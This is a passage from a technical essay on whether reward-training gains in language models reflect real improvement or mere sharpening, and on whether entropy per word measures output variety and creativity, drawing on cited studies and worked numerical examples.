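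### How much of a gain is sharpening?

Suppose a scorer gives endings for the Walden Pond sentence these points: 8 for *clear*, 6 for *blue*, and 2 each for *green* and *still*. The untrained model averages 5.5 points. After reward training, *clear* has become the most likely ending and the average has risen to 7.09.

| Source of the word | blue | clear | green | still | Entropy (bits) | Average score |
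|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, temperature 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 | 5.50 |
| Untrained, temperature 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.19 | 6.00 |
| Reward-trained, temperature 1 | 0.182 | 0.727 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.19 | 7.09 |
| Untrained, best of 3 | 0.406 | 0.578 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 1.09 | 7.09 |

At temperature 0.5, the untrained model has the same entropy as the trained one and scores 6.00. Lowering the temperature therefore recovers 0.5 of the 1.59 points gained, or 31%. The other 69% comes from giving *clear* a higher probability than *blue*, which changing the temperature cannot do. At its best temperature, the untrained model averages only 6.11.

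Best-of-3 recovers the whole gain because it uses the scorer to choose among outputs. Lowering the temperature measures how much the model gains from greater predictability alone, while best-of-n measures how much it could gain by selecting from outputs it already produces. A gain that best-of-n can match is therefore not necessarily due to sharpening.

### The temperature control in practice

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, compared untrained models at ordinary and low temperature with versions that GRPO had trained on mathematics. These are the percentages of MATH500 problems solved in one attempt:

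| Model | Untrained | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

A low temperature recovered 67% of GRPO's gain for the first model and 54% for the second. For the third, GRPO barely helped, and a low temperature did far better. A study that reported only the first and last columns would have credited training with large gains that lowering the temperature can provide.

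The results were less consistent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness in which another model compares the responses with a rival's. A low temperature cut Qwen2.5-7B's score from 7.1 to 5.3, while GRPO raised it to 7.6. Phi-3.5-mini scored higher with a low temperature (18.2) than with GRPO (16.7). Researchers therefore have to measure how much predictability helps each model in open-ended writing.

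We include a column for power sampling because it sharpens the distribution over whole outputs, while a low temperature sharpens each token choice separately. Suppose a model writes "kings slept" 44% of the time, and "dragons flew" and "dragons slept" 28% each. At temperature 0.5, the first word is *kings* only 38% of the time, because *dragons* is the likelier opening. Squaring the probabilities of whole stories instead raises "kings slept" to 55%, because it is the likeliest story.

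Sampling exactly from the power distribution would require summing over all possible texts. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly rewriting a text from a random point onwards and accepting or rejecting each new version, largely based on its likelihood. This uses nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports a version more than ten times faster, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's entropy to guide the rewriting.

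Talwar and colleagues doubt that these samplers reach the power distribution. In one sampler, which tracks 64 partial texts at once, the final texts had only six distinct beginnings among them. A simple procedure that periodically kept the most likely partial texts gave much the same gains. When they fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more faithfully, accuracy was higher than with low-temperature sampling only if the model was already fairly well suited to the task. Favouring likely text clearly helps on these problems, but it is less clear that the power distribution is the right target.

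### Comparing whole curves

Comparing models at a single low temperature can be unfair, since the trained model might also improve at a different setting. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) dealt with this problem in *Language GANs Falling Short*. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) train a generator to produce text that a second network, trained to detect generated text, classifies as real. Several papers had reported that GANs produced better samples than ordinary language models, but most had measured only quality.

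In one standard test, a fixed network stands in for the real world, and the quality of generated text is measured by its surprisal under that network, where lower is better. An ordinary language model scored 9.40 at temperature 1, and four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74. At temperature 0.4, the same model scored 5.50, better than all four GANs. At 0.001 it scored 4.58, but at temperatures this low a model writes practically the same text every time.

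Caccia and colleagues therefore proposed a temperature sweep to test whether a model has improved or is "just reducing the entropy of the distribution". They sample from each model at many temperatures, plot quality against diversity, and compare the resulting curves. If the new model's curve overlaps the old one's, changing the old model's temperature would give the same gain. In their experiments, ordinary models had the better curve throughout.

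Which model looks better can depend on the measure. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) used the same sweep and found its GAN slightly ahead of an ordinary model on one combined measure, but the ordinary model's samples appeared more diverse on another.

Researchers still compare models this way. In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested their training method against standard GRPO at several sampling temperatures and found it about four points better across the range. Shin and colleagues instead vary the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and plot reward against quality.

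To check a reward gain, one can plot reward against entropy per word. Varying the untrained model's temperature gives a curve, and the trained model's height above that curve is the gain at equal entropy. In the storytelling experiment, entropy per word hardly changed, so the untrained model matches the trained model's entropy at a temperature close to 1, and almost the whole gain remains. This is the best argument for the study's use of entropy, but it assumes that the plotted average is reliable, and it rules out only a general sharpening of word choices.

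### The best-of-n control in practice

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on example replies and then trained it with GRPO to increase its score from a published reward model. During GRPO training, the entropy of the first token fell steadily and replies to the same prompt became more alike. When Tomihari sampled several outputs from each model and kept the best, the GRPO model's reward advantage over the supervised model shrank as the number of samples grew. Tomihari concludes that part of the reward gain comes from concentrating probability on fewer outputs.

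A shrinking gap suggests concentration. Suppose the supervised model's rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trained model's have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. With one output each, the average gap is 1. The best of 16 outputs averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the models' best rewards average 1.77 and 1.88, and the gap is only 0.12. If training had raised the mean without narrowing the spread, the gap would have stayed at 1. But a ceiling on the reward would also close the gap, since both models would reach it with enough outputs.

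Tomihari attributes the concentration to the model having quite similar internal representations of different texts. Rewarding a token in one context therefore tends to make it more likely in others, which spreads the model's existing preferences.

The choice of $n$ affects how demanding the control is. If scores never tie, keeping the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of an output at quantile $u$ of the scores by $n u^{n-1}$, and the divergence from the original model is

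$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

A divergence of 6 nats, probably the level in the storytelling experiment, corresponds to best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ of about 1,100. Comparing the trained student with the best of four stories from the pretrained student would therefore be too easy a test, because the trained student could move much further from the pretrained one than best-of-four sampling does.

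### Tasks where higher entropy helps

Gai and colleagues found that favoring predictable text helped on one task and hurt on another. They added either a penalty or a bonus for entropy to GRPO. The penalty, which favors predictable text, helped on MATH500 but hurt on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target. The bonus had the opposite effect on each task.

They attribute the difference to how many correct solutions a problem has. For four tasks, they estimated the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem and measured how an entropy bonus changed the chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

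| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The pattern is neat, but it comes from only four tasks, and allowing eight attempts favours a model whose answers vary. A prompt for a fairy tale has many acceptable answers, which suggests that sharpening should help less there than in mathematics. But the storytelling teacher graded one story at a time, and a small model's unlikely words can easily make a story incoherent. The table doesn't show which effect is larger.

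### Is it a genuine improvement?

One view is that sharpening is a real gain because people usually ask a model for one output and want it to be good. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* describes models as having hidden knowledge. A model's own certainty can be used to identify good responses, but finding those responses takes a lot of computation. A model trained to produce them directly avoids this computation when it is used. Karan and Du's sampler needs about nine times as many tokens to get similar results.

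The opposing view is that such a model has gained no new ability and may solve a narrower range of problems. Gai and colleagues compared a GRPO-trained model with its untrained version, counting a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. The trained model led by 9.5 points with one attempt and by 0.7 with 2,048, but trailed by 3.8 with 8,192. Some problems that the untrained model could occasionally solve had become practically unsolvable for the trained one.

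Sharpening does not always lower the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. Karan and Du found that power sampling did as well as the untrained model even with many attempts, and Talwar and colleagues found that modest fine-tuning towards the power distribution raised that chance.

Whether sharpening counts as a gain depends on what someone claims for the training. It counts if the claim is that users get better text, unless a lower temperature would give them the same text without the training. If the claim is instead that the model learned something from feedback, the part of the reward gain that a lower temperature recovers should be subtracted.

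Mayer Martins and colleagues make the second kind of claim when they equate 1 million words of feedback with 410 million words of pretraining. Flat entropy suggests that their reward-trained students did not improve by sharpening. But the students without reward training wrote at temperature 1, which may have lowered their scores. To test this, one could have each of these students write a few thousand stories at temperatures between 0.5 and 1 and grade them with Llama. If the 90-million-word student reached 2.3 points, its average after reward training, then lowering the temperature would have raised its score as much as the feedback did, though by a different mechanism.

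## Does entropy per word track the variety a reader would notice?

Suppose two hypothetical models write 100-word stories. The first, the anthology model, can write 1,024 different stories, all equally likely. Each begins with a different word, so the first word determines the other 99. The second, the synonym model, always tells the same story, but at ten points it chooses between two equally likely synonyms, such as *big* and *large*.

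Both models have a sequence entropy of 10 bits, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024, and both have 0.1 bits per word. But a reader would easily tell them apart. Two samples from the anthology model are almost always different stories, while two samples from the synonym model have the same plot and differ by five words on average.

The chain rule shows what entropy per word leaves out. If $Z$ is the plot of a story $Y$, and every text has exactly one plot, then

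$$H(Y) = H(Z) + H(Y \mid Z)$$

The total entropy is the uncertainty about the plot plus the average uncertainty about the wording once the plot is known. The anthology model has 10 bits of uncertainty about the plot and none about the wording, while the synonym model has none about the plot and 10 bits about the wording. Entropy per word cannot show how the total is divided between plot and wording.

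Plotting entropy by position would distinguish these two models, since all the anthology model's uncertainty is in its first word. But it would not distinguish the anthology model from one that begins with one of 1,024 equally likely names for its hero and then generates the same story every time, because their entropy would match at every position.

Wording probably accounts for most of the entropy in real stories. At 4.5 nats per word, roughly the level in the storytelling experiment if the unit was nats, a 60-word story has 270 nats. A choice among 1,024 equally likely plots would account for 6.9 of those, so going from 1,024 plots to one would lower entropy per word by only 0.12 nats. Entropy per word is therefore a good guide to variety only if plot and wording tend to lose variety together.

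### Evidence that they move together

Jin and colleagues tested this while training their mathematics model. In separate runs, they added a small or a larger bonus for entropy, a penalty for it, or neither. During each run they sampled answers to competition problems and measured how varied the wording was:

$$\text{n-gram diversity} = \prod_{n=1}^{5} \frac{U_n}{C_n}$$

Here $C_n$ is the number of $n$-word phrases in the answers and $U_n$ is the number of distinct ones. The result is 1 if no phrase ever repeats and close to 0 if the answers share most of their phrases. Its rank correlation with entropy averaged 0.88 over the four runs, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together.

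The correlation seems to reflect more than a shared downward trend. Two quantities that both fall steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are barely related, but in the run with the larger bonus, entropy rose throughout the later part of training. The correlation averaged 0.88 across the four runs, so it was at least 0.52 in this one, even if it was perfect in the other three.

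However, this evidence is about wording and comes from one model's solutions to mathematics problems. N-gram diversity would distinguish the anthology model from the synonym model, whose samples share most of their phrases. But it would not distinguish a model with many plots from one that completely rewords the same plot each time.

### Uncertainty about tokens and about answers

In mathematics, researchers can measure variety of content more directly, because each solution ends in an answer. They sample many solutions to a problem, count how often each final answer occurs, and compute the entropy of those frequencies, which is called answer-level entropy.

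*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports both kinds of entropy for two versions of a reward-training algorithm, called GSPO and GSPO-N.

| Benchmark | Algorithm | Answer-level entropy | Token-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less varied answers | GSPO | 1.641 | 0.087 |
| Less varied answers | GSPO-N | 1.696 | 0.095 |
| More varied answers | GSPO | 4.878 | 0.065 |
| More varied answers | GSPO-N | 4.943 | 0.075 |

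On each benchmark, the model version with higher token entropy also gave more varied answers. But the benchmark with far more varied answers had the lower token entropy, possibly because its solutions are longer, which lowers the average. So token entropy may rank two models correctly on the same prompts but be misleading about which prompts get more varied answers.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions during training. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared reasoning models before and after reward training. In some of them, average token entropy rose while answer-level entropy fell.

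The chain rule allows token entropy to rise while answer-level entropy falls, because the final answer is only a small part of a solution. Suppose a model writes 100-token solutions and gives each of two final answers half the time. The answer has 1 bit of entropy and the working has 99, for an average of 1 bit per token. After training, the model always gives the same answer, but its working has 120 bits. Token entropy has risen by 20%, even though answer-level entropy has fallen to zero.

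High token entropy also does not guarantee that a model keeps its range of correct solutions. Wu and colleagues tested ProRL-1.5B-v2, which comes from a training project that used several methods to prevent entropy from collapsing. They gave this model and the version from before that training up to thousands of attempts at each of 3,404 questions. Both solved 2,388 of them at least once. The trained model solved another 48 that the earlier version never solved, but it failed on 175 that the earlier version did solve.

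The methods may still have helped, since losses might have been greater without them. The trained model was also much more reliable on many of the questions that both models could solve. In one graph-colouring task, it succeeded on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the untrained model.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for such losses. GRPO learns by comparing several answers to the same question, so a question has no direct effect on an update if all its sampled answers are wrong. Easier questions then determine how the model changes, and those changes can make rare correct answers to hard questions even rarer. The researchers drew 256 answers to each question from a small mathematics model. Of the test questions it answered correctly one to four times before training, 16.7% had no correct answers afterwards.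 Answer-level entropy fell for questions of every difficulty.

*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) gives a less direct example. It trained a model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Token entropy dropped sharply when the reward depended only on the answer, but stayed higher throughout when the reward also depended on the response's format. With the format reward, however, nearly every response contained Python code, up from 35.1% before training, and the model did not work through the code to reach its answer. A reader would notice the uniform format despite the higher token entropy.

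### The "alignment tax"

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) argues that preference training can make a model's responses nearly identical while much of its token entropy remains. Liu had models give ten answers to each question from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Liu then used software to group answers that shared enough word pairs, and counted the questions whose ten answers all fell into one group.

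For one model, Zephyr, Liu measured both quantities at each stage of training:

| Stage | Token entropy (nats) | Questions with a single group of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.175 | 0.0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 1.055 | 1.5% |
| After DPO | 0.776 | 4.0% |

Token entropy fell by 34% overall, most of it from DPO. Liu describes DPO as collapsing response diversity, but 96% of the questions still had at least two groups of answers afterward. That share also fell, so these figures are weak evidence that the two measures diverge. The share could miss a lot of narrowing, because a question that went from nine groups of answers to two would still count.

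The effect was much larger in Qwen3-14B, where 1.0% of questions had a single group in the base version and 28.5% did in the tuned one. In Tulu-3, another model with preference training, the share was only 0.5%. The size of the effect depends on the model and its training, and the detailed entropy figures come from a model in which the effect was small.

Liu's temperature test is better evidence that entropy per word can change without a matching change in the variety a reader would notice. Raising the temperature flattens every next-token distribution, but in the main experiment on a tuned model, the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one group dropped only from 40% at temperature 1 to 38% at 1.5. On questions where all the answers agreed, token entropy was also higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, while a measure based on differences between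 the ten answers did no better than chance.

How similar the answers seem depends on how one compares them. When Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, 40% of the answer sets formed a single group. This rose to 79% when Liu instead grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations in another model. Grouping by word pairs can miss paraphrases, and grouping by numerical representations can merge answers that a reader would consider different.

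### Constant entropy in image models

Image models provide an extreme case. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied models that start from random noise and turn it into a picture over many steps. At each step, the model computes a mean and adds random noise of a preset size. The entropy of a step depends only on the size of the noise and the number of dimensions:

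$$H_t = \frac{d}{2}\left(1 + \log 2\pi s_t^2\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $s_t$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Reward training changes the mean, which does not appear in the formula, so it cannot change the entropy. But the pictures can still become more alike. Tan and colleagues show portraits that look very similar to each other after reward training, and living rooms that do too. The measured variety of the images fell during training while the entropy stayed constant.

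For example, suppose the last step adds a small amount of noise to a mean that is −10 for half the pictures and +10 for the rest. If training makes the mean +10 every time, the entropy of the step doesn't change, but one of the two kinds of picture disappears.

The constancy is built into these models, so it doesn't show how often a flat curve is misleading for text, where reward training can change every next-token probability. Tan and colleagues propose measuring entropy in a space that reflects what people see, such as the internal representation of an image-recognition model. The equivalent for stories would be to compare plots or meanings instead of tokens.

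### Wording and meaning in Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that PPO made a model's summaries less varied in both wording and meaning than supervised fine-tuning did. They compared two training methods, but most current models go through several stages in sequence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces where variety disappears in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a copy of the 7-billion-parameter model after each stage.

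They tested 13 versions. One is the base model. Three belong to the Think line, which learns to write out its reasoning before answering, and three to the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reward training. The other six, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reward training, as the storytelling students did.

Each version wrote 16 outputs for every prompt in 15 tasks, including summarising, coding, mathematics and story writing. Karouzos and colleagues removed any written-out reasoning and compared only the final answers, using four measures:

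- Lexical diversity counts the distinct phrases of one to five tokens in the 16 outputs, adjusted for their total length.
- Semantic diversity is the average distance between the outputs after a separate model has converted each one into a vector that represents its meaning. Zero means that all the outputs are alike.
- The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs, from 1 to 16.
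- Logical diversity uses a classifier to judge whether the outputs imply or contradict one another.

The table shows how much semantic diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's level, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reward training | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
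| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up with about the same diversity but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. The Think line was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models, while the Instruct line used a wider range of sources. The two lines aren't fully comparable, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model. Instruct's 38% loss is therefore the net loss after it regained some of the variety that the Think model had lost.

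Reward training had little effect on average, but some of the individual changes were large. On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, it reduced the Instruct line's variety by 37% of the base level. The two kinds of variety can also move in opposite directions within a single stage. In the Think line, reward training slightly increased variety of meaning on most tasks but reduced variety of wording on nearly all of them.

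The contrast is much greater in story writing:

| Version | Lexical diversity | Semantic diversity | Effective number of stories (of 16) | Wins against base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.23 | 0.54 | 6.9 | |
| Think, after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.24 | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.83 | 0.21 | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, final | 0.79 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 97.3% |
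| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.29–0.40 | 0.52–0.55 | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

The final Think model used a much wider range of phrases than the base model, but its stories were far more alike in meaning. GPT-4.1-mini, which judged the stories, chose them over the base model's 97.3% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the stories became better but more formulaic.

The rise in lexical diversity may partly reflect less repetition within each story. The measure pools all 16 outputs, so a base model that repeats its own sentences gets a low score even if its stories differ from one another. The sampling temperature of 0.6 may have increased this repetition. At the settings its developers recommend, including a temperature of 1, the base model's lexical diversity on stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23.

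Sampling settings explain little of the loss in semantic diversity. The base model scored 0.59 with the recommended settings instead of 0.54, so the comparison at the 0.6 setting slightly understates the decline. A more serious problem is that a base model often strays from the prompt. A program that compares meanings would rate sixteen texts on unrelated subjects as very diverse, but some of that diversity would be useless to someone who had asked for a particular kind of story.

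The logical measure also suggests a less complete collapse than the semantic scores do. The base model scored 1.16, Think 1.12 and Instruct 1.02. All three are above 1, the score at which outputs on average neither imply nor contradict each other. The final models may therefore describe different events within similar kinds of story. But the classifier compares sentences in the same position in each text, which is a crude way to compare plots.

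Karouzos and colleagues did not measure token entropy, but Cheng and colleagues found that it fell after tuning in all three model families they tested, on every task including storytelling. If the same is true of Olmo 3, entropy would correctly indicate that its stories had become more alike, while lexical diversity would indicate the opposite. The strong correlation that Jin and colleagues found between entropy and varied phrasing would then hold within a reward-training run, but not when comparing a base model with its finished version.

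The RL-Zero models, which are the closest match to the storytelling students, kept almost all their variety on stories. They wrote no better than the base model, though, because their rewards were for mathematics, code and following instructions. Their results show that reward training need not make stories less varied when the reward is for something else, but provide little evidence about what happens when the stories themselves are rewarded.

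### Lost errors or lost variety?

A model that makes fewer mistakes usually produces less varied output, because there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose a model solves a problem in eight of 16 attempts, using two methods, and makes a different mistake in each of the other eight. If training makes all 16 attempts correct and preserves both methods, the outputs are less diverse but the model has lost nothing useful. If all 16 attempts now use the same method, the model has lost a way of solving the problem.

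To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured semantic diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, both over all 16 outputs and over only the correct ones. They treat the loss of diversity among correct outputs as genuine narrowing, and the rest of the loss as the removal of errors.

| Task | Share of lost diversity that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 83.4% |
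| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Simple programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

These shares depend on how they are calculated. For the final Think model on the three mathematics sets, the share calculated from the study's figures is about 70%. The correct-only measure also requires at least two correct outputs for a prompt, so models with different success rates are partly compared on different problems. Still, the gap between instruction following and HumanEval is large enough to suggest that a loss in diversity means different things on different tasks.

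Errors can also look like variety. In another part of the study, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning, and report that this did not restore diversity on any task. But their figures for summaries of Reddit posts show semantic diversity rising from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The share of summaries that the judge preferred to a human-written reference fell from 38.2% to 12.5%, so much of the restored variety may have come from worse summaries.

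When a model's answers really do become less varied, sampling it repeatedly helps less. When the base model answered each GSM8K problem 16 times and took its most common answer, accuracy rose from 56.0% to 80.4%. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, partly because it was already right about 93% of the time and partly because its answers were nearly identical. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common answer lowered accuracy for every model, since the most common answer can be a popular misconception.

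The researchers did not apply this split to stories, which have no correct answers. Part of the fall from 0.54 to 0.20 could come from removing incoherent or irrelevant stories, and part from making good stories more alike. Most readers would regret only the second loss of variety.

### Why another study found less loss of content

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their programming experiments, preference-tuned models produced less variety of form but no less of content. By the measure they favor, these models produced more diverse output than base or supervised models in both programming and creative writing.

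They used 108 programming prompts that describe a function's input but not what the function should do, so very different programs are acceptable. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something each time. Two valid programs have the same meaning if they give identical outputs on every test, however different their code looks. Comparing outputs avoids relying on another model to judge meaning.

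For 100 story prompts, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to rate each story's quality $V$ and the similarity of each pair, both from 0 to 1. The effective distance between stories $a$ and $b$ is

$$d(a,b) = V(a)\,V(b)\,\big(1-\mathrm{Sim}(a,b)\big)$$

This formula explains much of the disagreement. Suppose a base model's stories have a quality of 0.2 and a similarity of 0.1, while a tuned model's have a quality of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.6. The effective distance is 0.036 for the base model and 0.256 for the tuned one, so the tuned model counts as about seven times as diverse, although its stories are much more alike. Karouzos and colleagues would report a large loss of diversity for the same two models, because their main measure ignores quality.

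Both studies find that tuned models use more varied wording in stories. Shypula and colleagues also find that, among high-quality programs, those from preference-tuned models vary less in meaning. Overall, the tuned models still produce more variety in meaning because a larger share of their programs is usable.

"Meaning" also refers to different things in the two sets of programming tasks. Each HumanEval problem specifies a function, so all correct programs should do the same thing and can differ only in method. Shypula and colleagues' prompts are open-ended, so the programs can do different things. A model could keep writing a wide range of programs for open-ended prompts and still always solve a specific problem in the same way.

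The result also depends on which model is used as the baseline. In the Think line of Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, while DPO and reward training together caused no net loss. Anyone who compared only the fine-tuned and final models would conclude that preference tuning had hardly affected semantic diversity.

The right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants ten usable story ideas should discount incoherent ones, as Shypula and colleagues do. But someone testing whether reward training has narrowed the range of stories has to measure quality and similarity separately, because a rise in quality can hide a fall in variety in a combined score.

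### Measuring entropy separately for successes and failures

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* proposes a similar separation for entropy itself. If a fixed rule marks every output as a success or a failure, and $p$ is the probability of success, then the chain rule gives

$$H(Y) = h(p) + p\,H(Y \mid \text{success}) + (1-p)\,H(Y \mid \text{failure})$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. For example, suppose that a model's successes have 20 bits of entropy, its failures have 60, and it succeeds half the time. Its total entropy is $1 + 10 + 30$, or 41 bits. If training raises the success rate to 90% and changes nothing else, the total falls to $0.5 + 18 + 6$, or 24.5 bits. Entropy has dropped by 40%, but the successful outputs are as varied as before.

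The paper tested this with two sizes of Qwen2.5, in their original versions and after training with six different algorithms. For all 12 models in the main comparison, token entropy was higher in failed solutions than in successful ones. Failures come mostly from harder questions, which could explain the difference, so the paper also compared solutions using only questions that the model sometimes solved and sometimes did not. Entropy was still higher in failed solutions for all 12 models, and in ten of them the difference was too large to be plausibly due to chance. Part of the usual fall in entropy during training on mathematics may therefore reflect fewer failures.

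The uncertainty among successful solutions can be split further into uncertainty about which strategy the model uses and uncertainty about how it writes that strategy out, which is the same distinction as plot and wording. The paper used a model to sort valid solutions by strategy, checked the sorting against human judgments, and calculated the effective number of strategies before and after training. The trained models kept 83.7% to 99.9% of their original number.

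One algorithm, GTPO, drove token entropy close to zero early in training, yet its two models kept 83.7% and 85.9% of their strategies. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting number of strategies. A model that started with an effective 1.2 strategies per problem would keep 83% even if it ended with only one. GTPO's models also kept the smallest share at each model size, so the lowest entropy coincided with the greatest loss of strategies.

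*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) makes a related split of each next-token distribution into scaffolding, such as stock connecting phrases, and content. These methods could show where entropy has changed, but someone has to decide what counts as a success, a strategy or content. For stories, that means choosing a minimum score and a rule for when two stories have the same plot.

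Splitting the stories by score could change how one reads the storytelling result. Suppose that low-scoring stories average 5 nats of entropy per word and high-scoring ones average 4, and that training raises the share of high-scoring stories from 10% to 40%. If all stories are the same length and nothing else changes, average entropy falls from 4.9 to 4.6 nats per word. If the average stayed flat despite this shift, the model would have become more uncertain within at least one of the two groups.

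## Is higher entropy a sign of creativity?

Researchers usually call something creative if it is both original and useful, the standard definition that Runco and Jaeger set out in 2012. In *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) apply this definition to stories, and take "useful" to mean that the text holds together and a reader can follow it. Entropy could bear only on originality, because it depends on how a model spreads its probabilities, whether or not the resulting text is any good. According to the survey *Creativity in AI* (2024), value is generally the hardest part of creativity to evaluate.

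A program that picks every word at random from a list of 1,000 has an entropy of $\log_2 1000$, or 9.97 bits per word. The storytelling students had at most about 7 bits per word, even if the published plot is in nats. The program therefore has higher entropy than the students, but it would never write a story. Peeperkorn and colleagues add that a text has to be recognisable as a story before anyone can judge whether it is a novel one, which rules out the program's output.

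A good surprise may barely affect a story's average surprisal per word. Suppose every word of a 100-word detective story has 4 bits of surprisal, except the one that reveals that the detective is the murderer. If the model gave that word a probability of 1 in 1,000, its surprisal is about 10 bits, which raises the story's average from 4 to 4.06. The possibility of the twist adds even less to the model's entropy. A choice between the usual ending at 99.9% and the twist at 0.1% has 0.011 bits of entropy, or about 0.0001 bits per word over the whole story. If reward training made the model write the twist every time, the entropy of that choice would fall to zero.

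Some measures of surprise capture such moments instead of averaging over them. *DeepCreativity* (2022) describes one that uses the most unexpected token in a text, and another that counts the tokens below a probability threshold. Both use probabilities from a separate "audience" network, which stands in for a reader.

### Unpredictable to whom?

Entropy per word reflects only the writing model's uncertainty. A reader has different expectations, and originality depends on what other people have already written.

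| Text | To the model | To a reader | Compared with existing writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An obscure ghost story, recited from memory | Predictable | Surprising | Copied |
| A stock phrase missing from the model's training data | Unpredictable | Familiar | Common |
| A new plot that training has made the model repeat | Predictable | Surprising the first time | New |
| Random words | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | New |

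Even with a good stand-in for the reader, surprisal can reward unusual wording rather than new ideas. *QUIET* (2026), a test in which models fill gaps in stories, warns that token surprisal mostly reflects how common the words are and is a poor measure of conceptual leaps. "The monarch expired" is less likely than "the king died", but it contains no new idea. *QUIET* instead measures how far each answer is in meaning from the average answer of 12 models. This comes closer to measuring originality, although an answer unlike those of the 12 models could still be a cliché to people.

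*Calibrated Surprise* (2026) tries to bring originality and value into one formula. It argues that excellent writing is hard to predict in general but almost forced once one knows everything the text has to achieve, such as what the plot and characters require. If $X$ is the text and $Y$ is the full set of constraints, the measure is the mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

This explains why a good twist can seem inevitable in hindsight. It also implies that high entropy is desirable only before the constraints are taken into account. But the formula measures quality only if someone has already chosen constraints $Y$ that make a text good. If $Y$ were a secret list of random words that the text had to match, $H(X)$ would be 9.97 bits per word and $H(X \mid Y)$ would be zero, so the random words would get an excellent score.

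### What happens when the temperature rises

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to raise entropy, and people often call temperature the creativity parameter. To test this, Peeperkorn and colleagues gave Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from 0.001 to 2, sampling each token from the 50 most likely. Thirty-six people each rated five stories from a set of 31 on five-point scales. They judged novelty by comparing each story with the one the model writes when it always picks the most likely token.

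For each one-unit increase in temperature, novelty ratings rose by about 0.31 points and stories became harder to follow by about 0.24 points. Raising the temperature from lowest to highest would therefore add only about 0.6 points of novelty. Temperature had no significant effect on how well the sentences were connected or how typical the stories were.

Novelty ratings also rose with a story's perplexity under the model, which is closer to a direct test of entropy. Perplexity had no significant effect on whether readers could follow the story. This is some of the better evidence that unpredictability to a model is related to novelty to a reader. But it comes from one prompt, and "novel" here means unlike one particular story, which is much easier to achieve than originality.

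In *Before and After Temperature*, Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues (2026) used far more prompts, having Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the teacher in the storytelling experiment, respond to 500 creative prompts at each of three temperatures. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked each set of three responses by creativity, with instructions to penalise incoherence. Responses tied for first each count as a first place, so the columns add up to more than 500.

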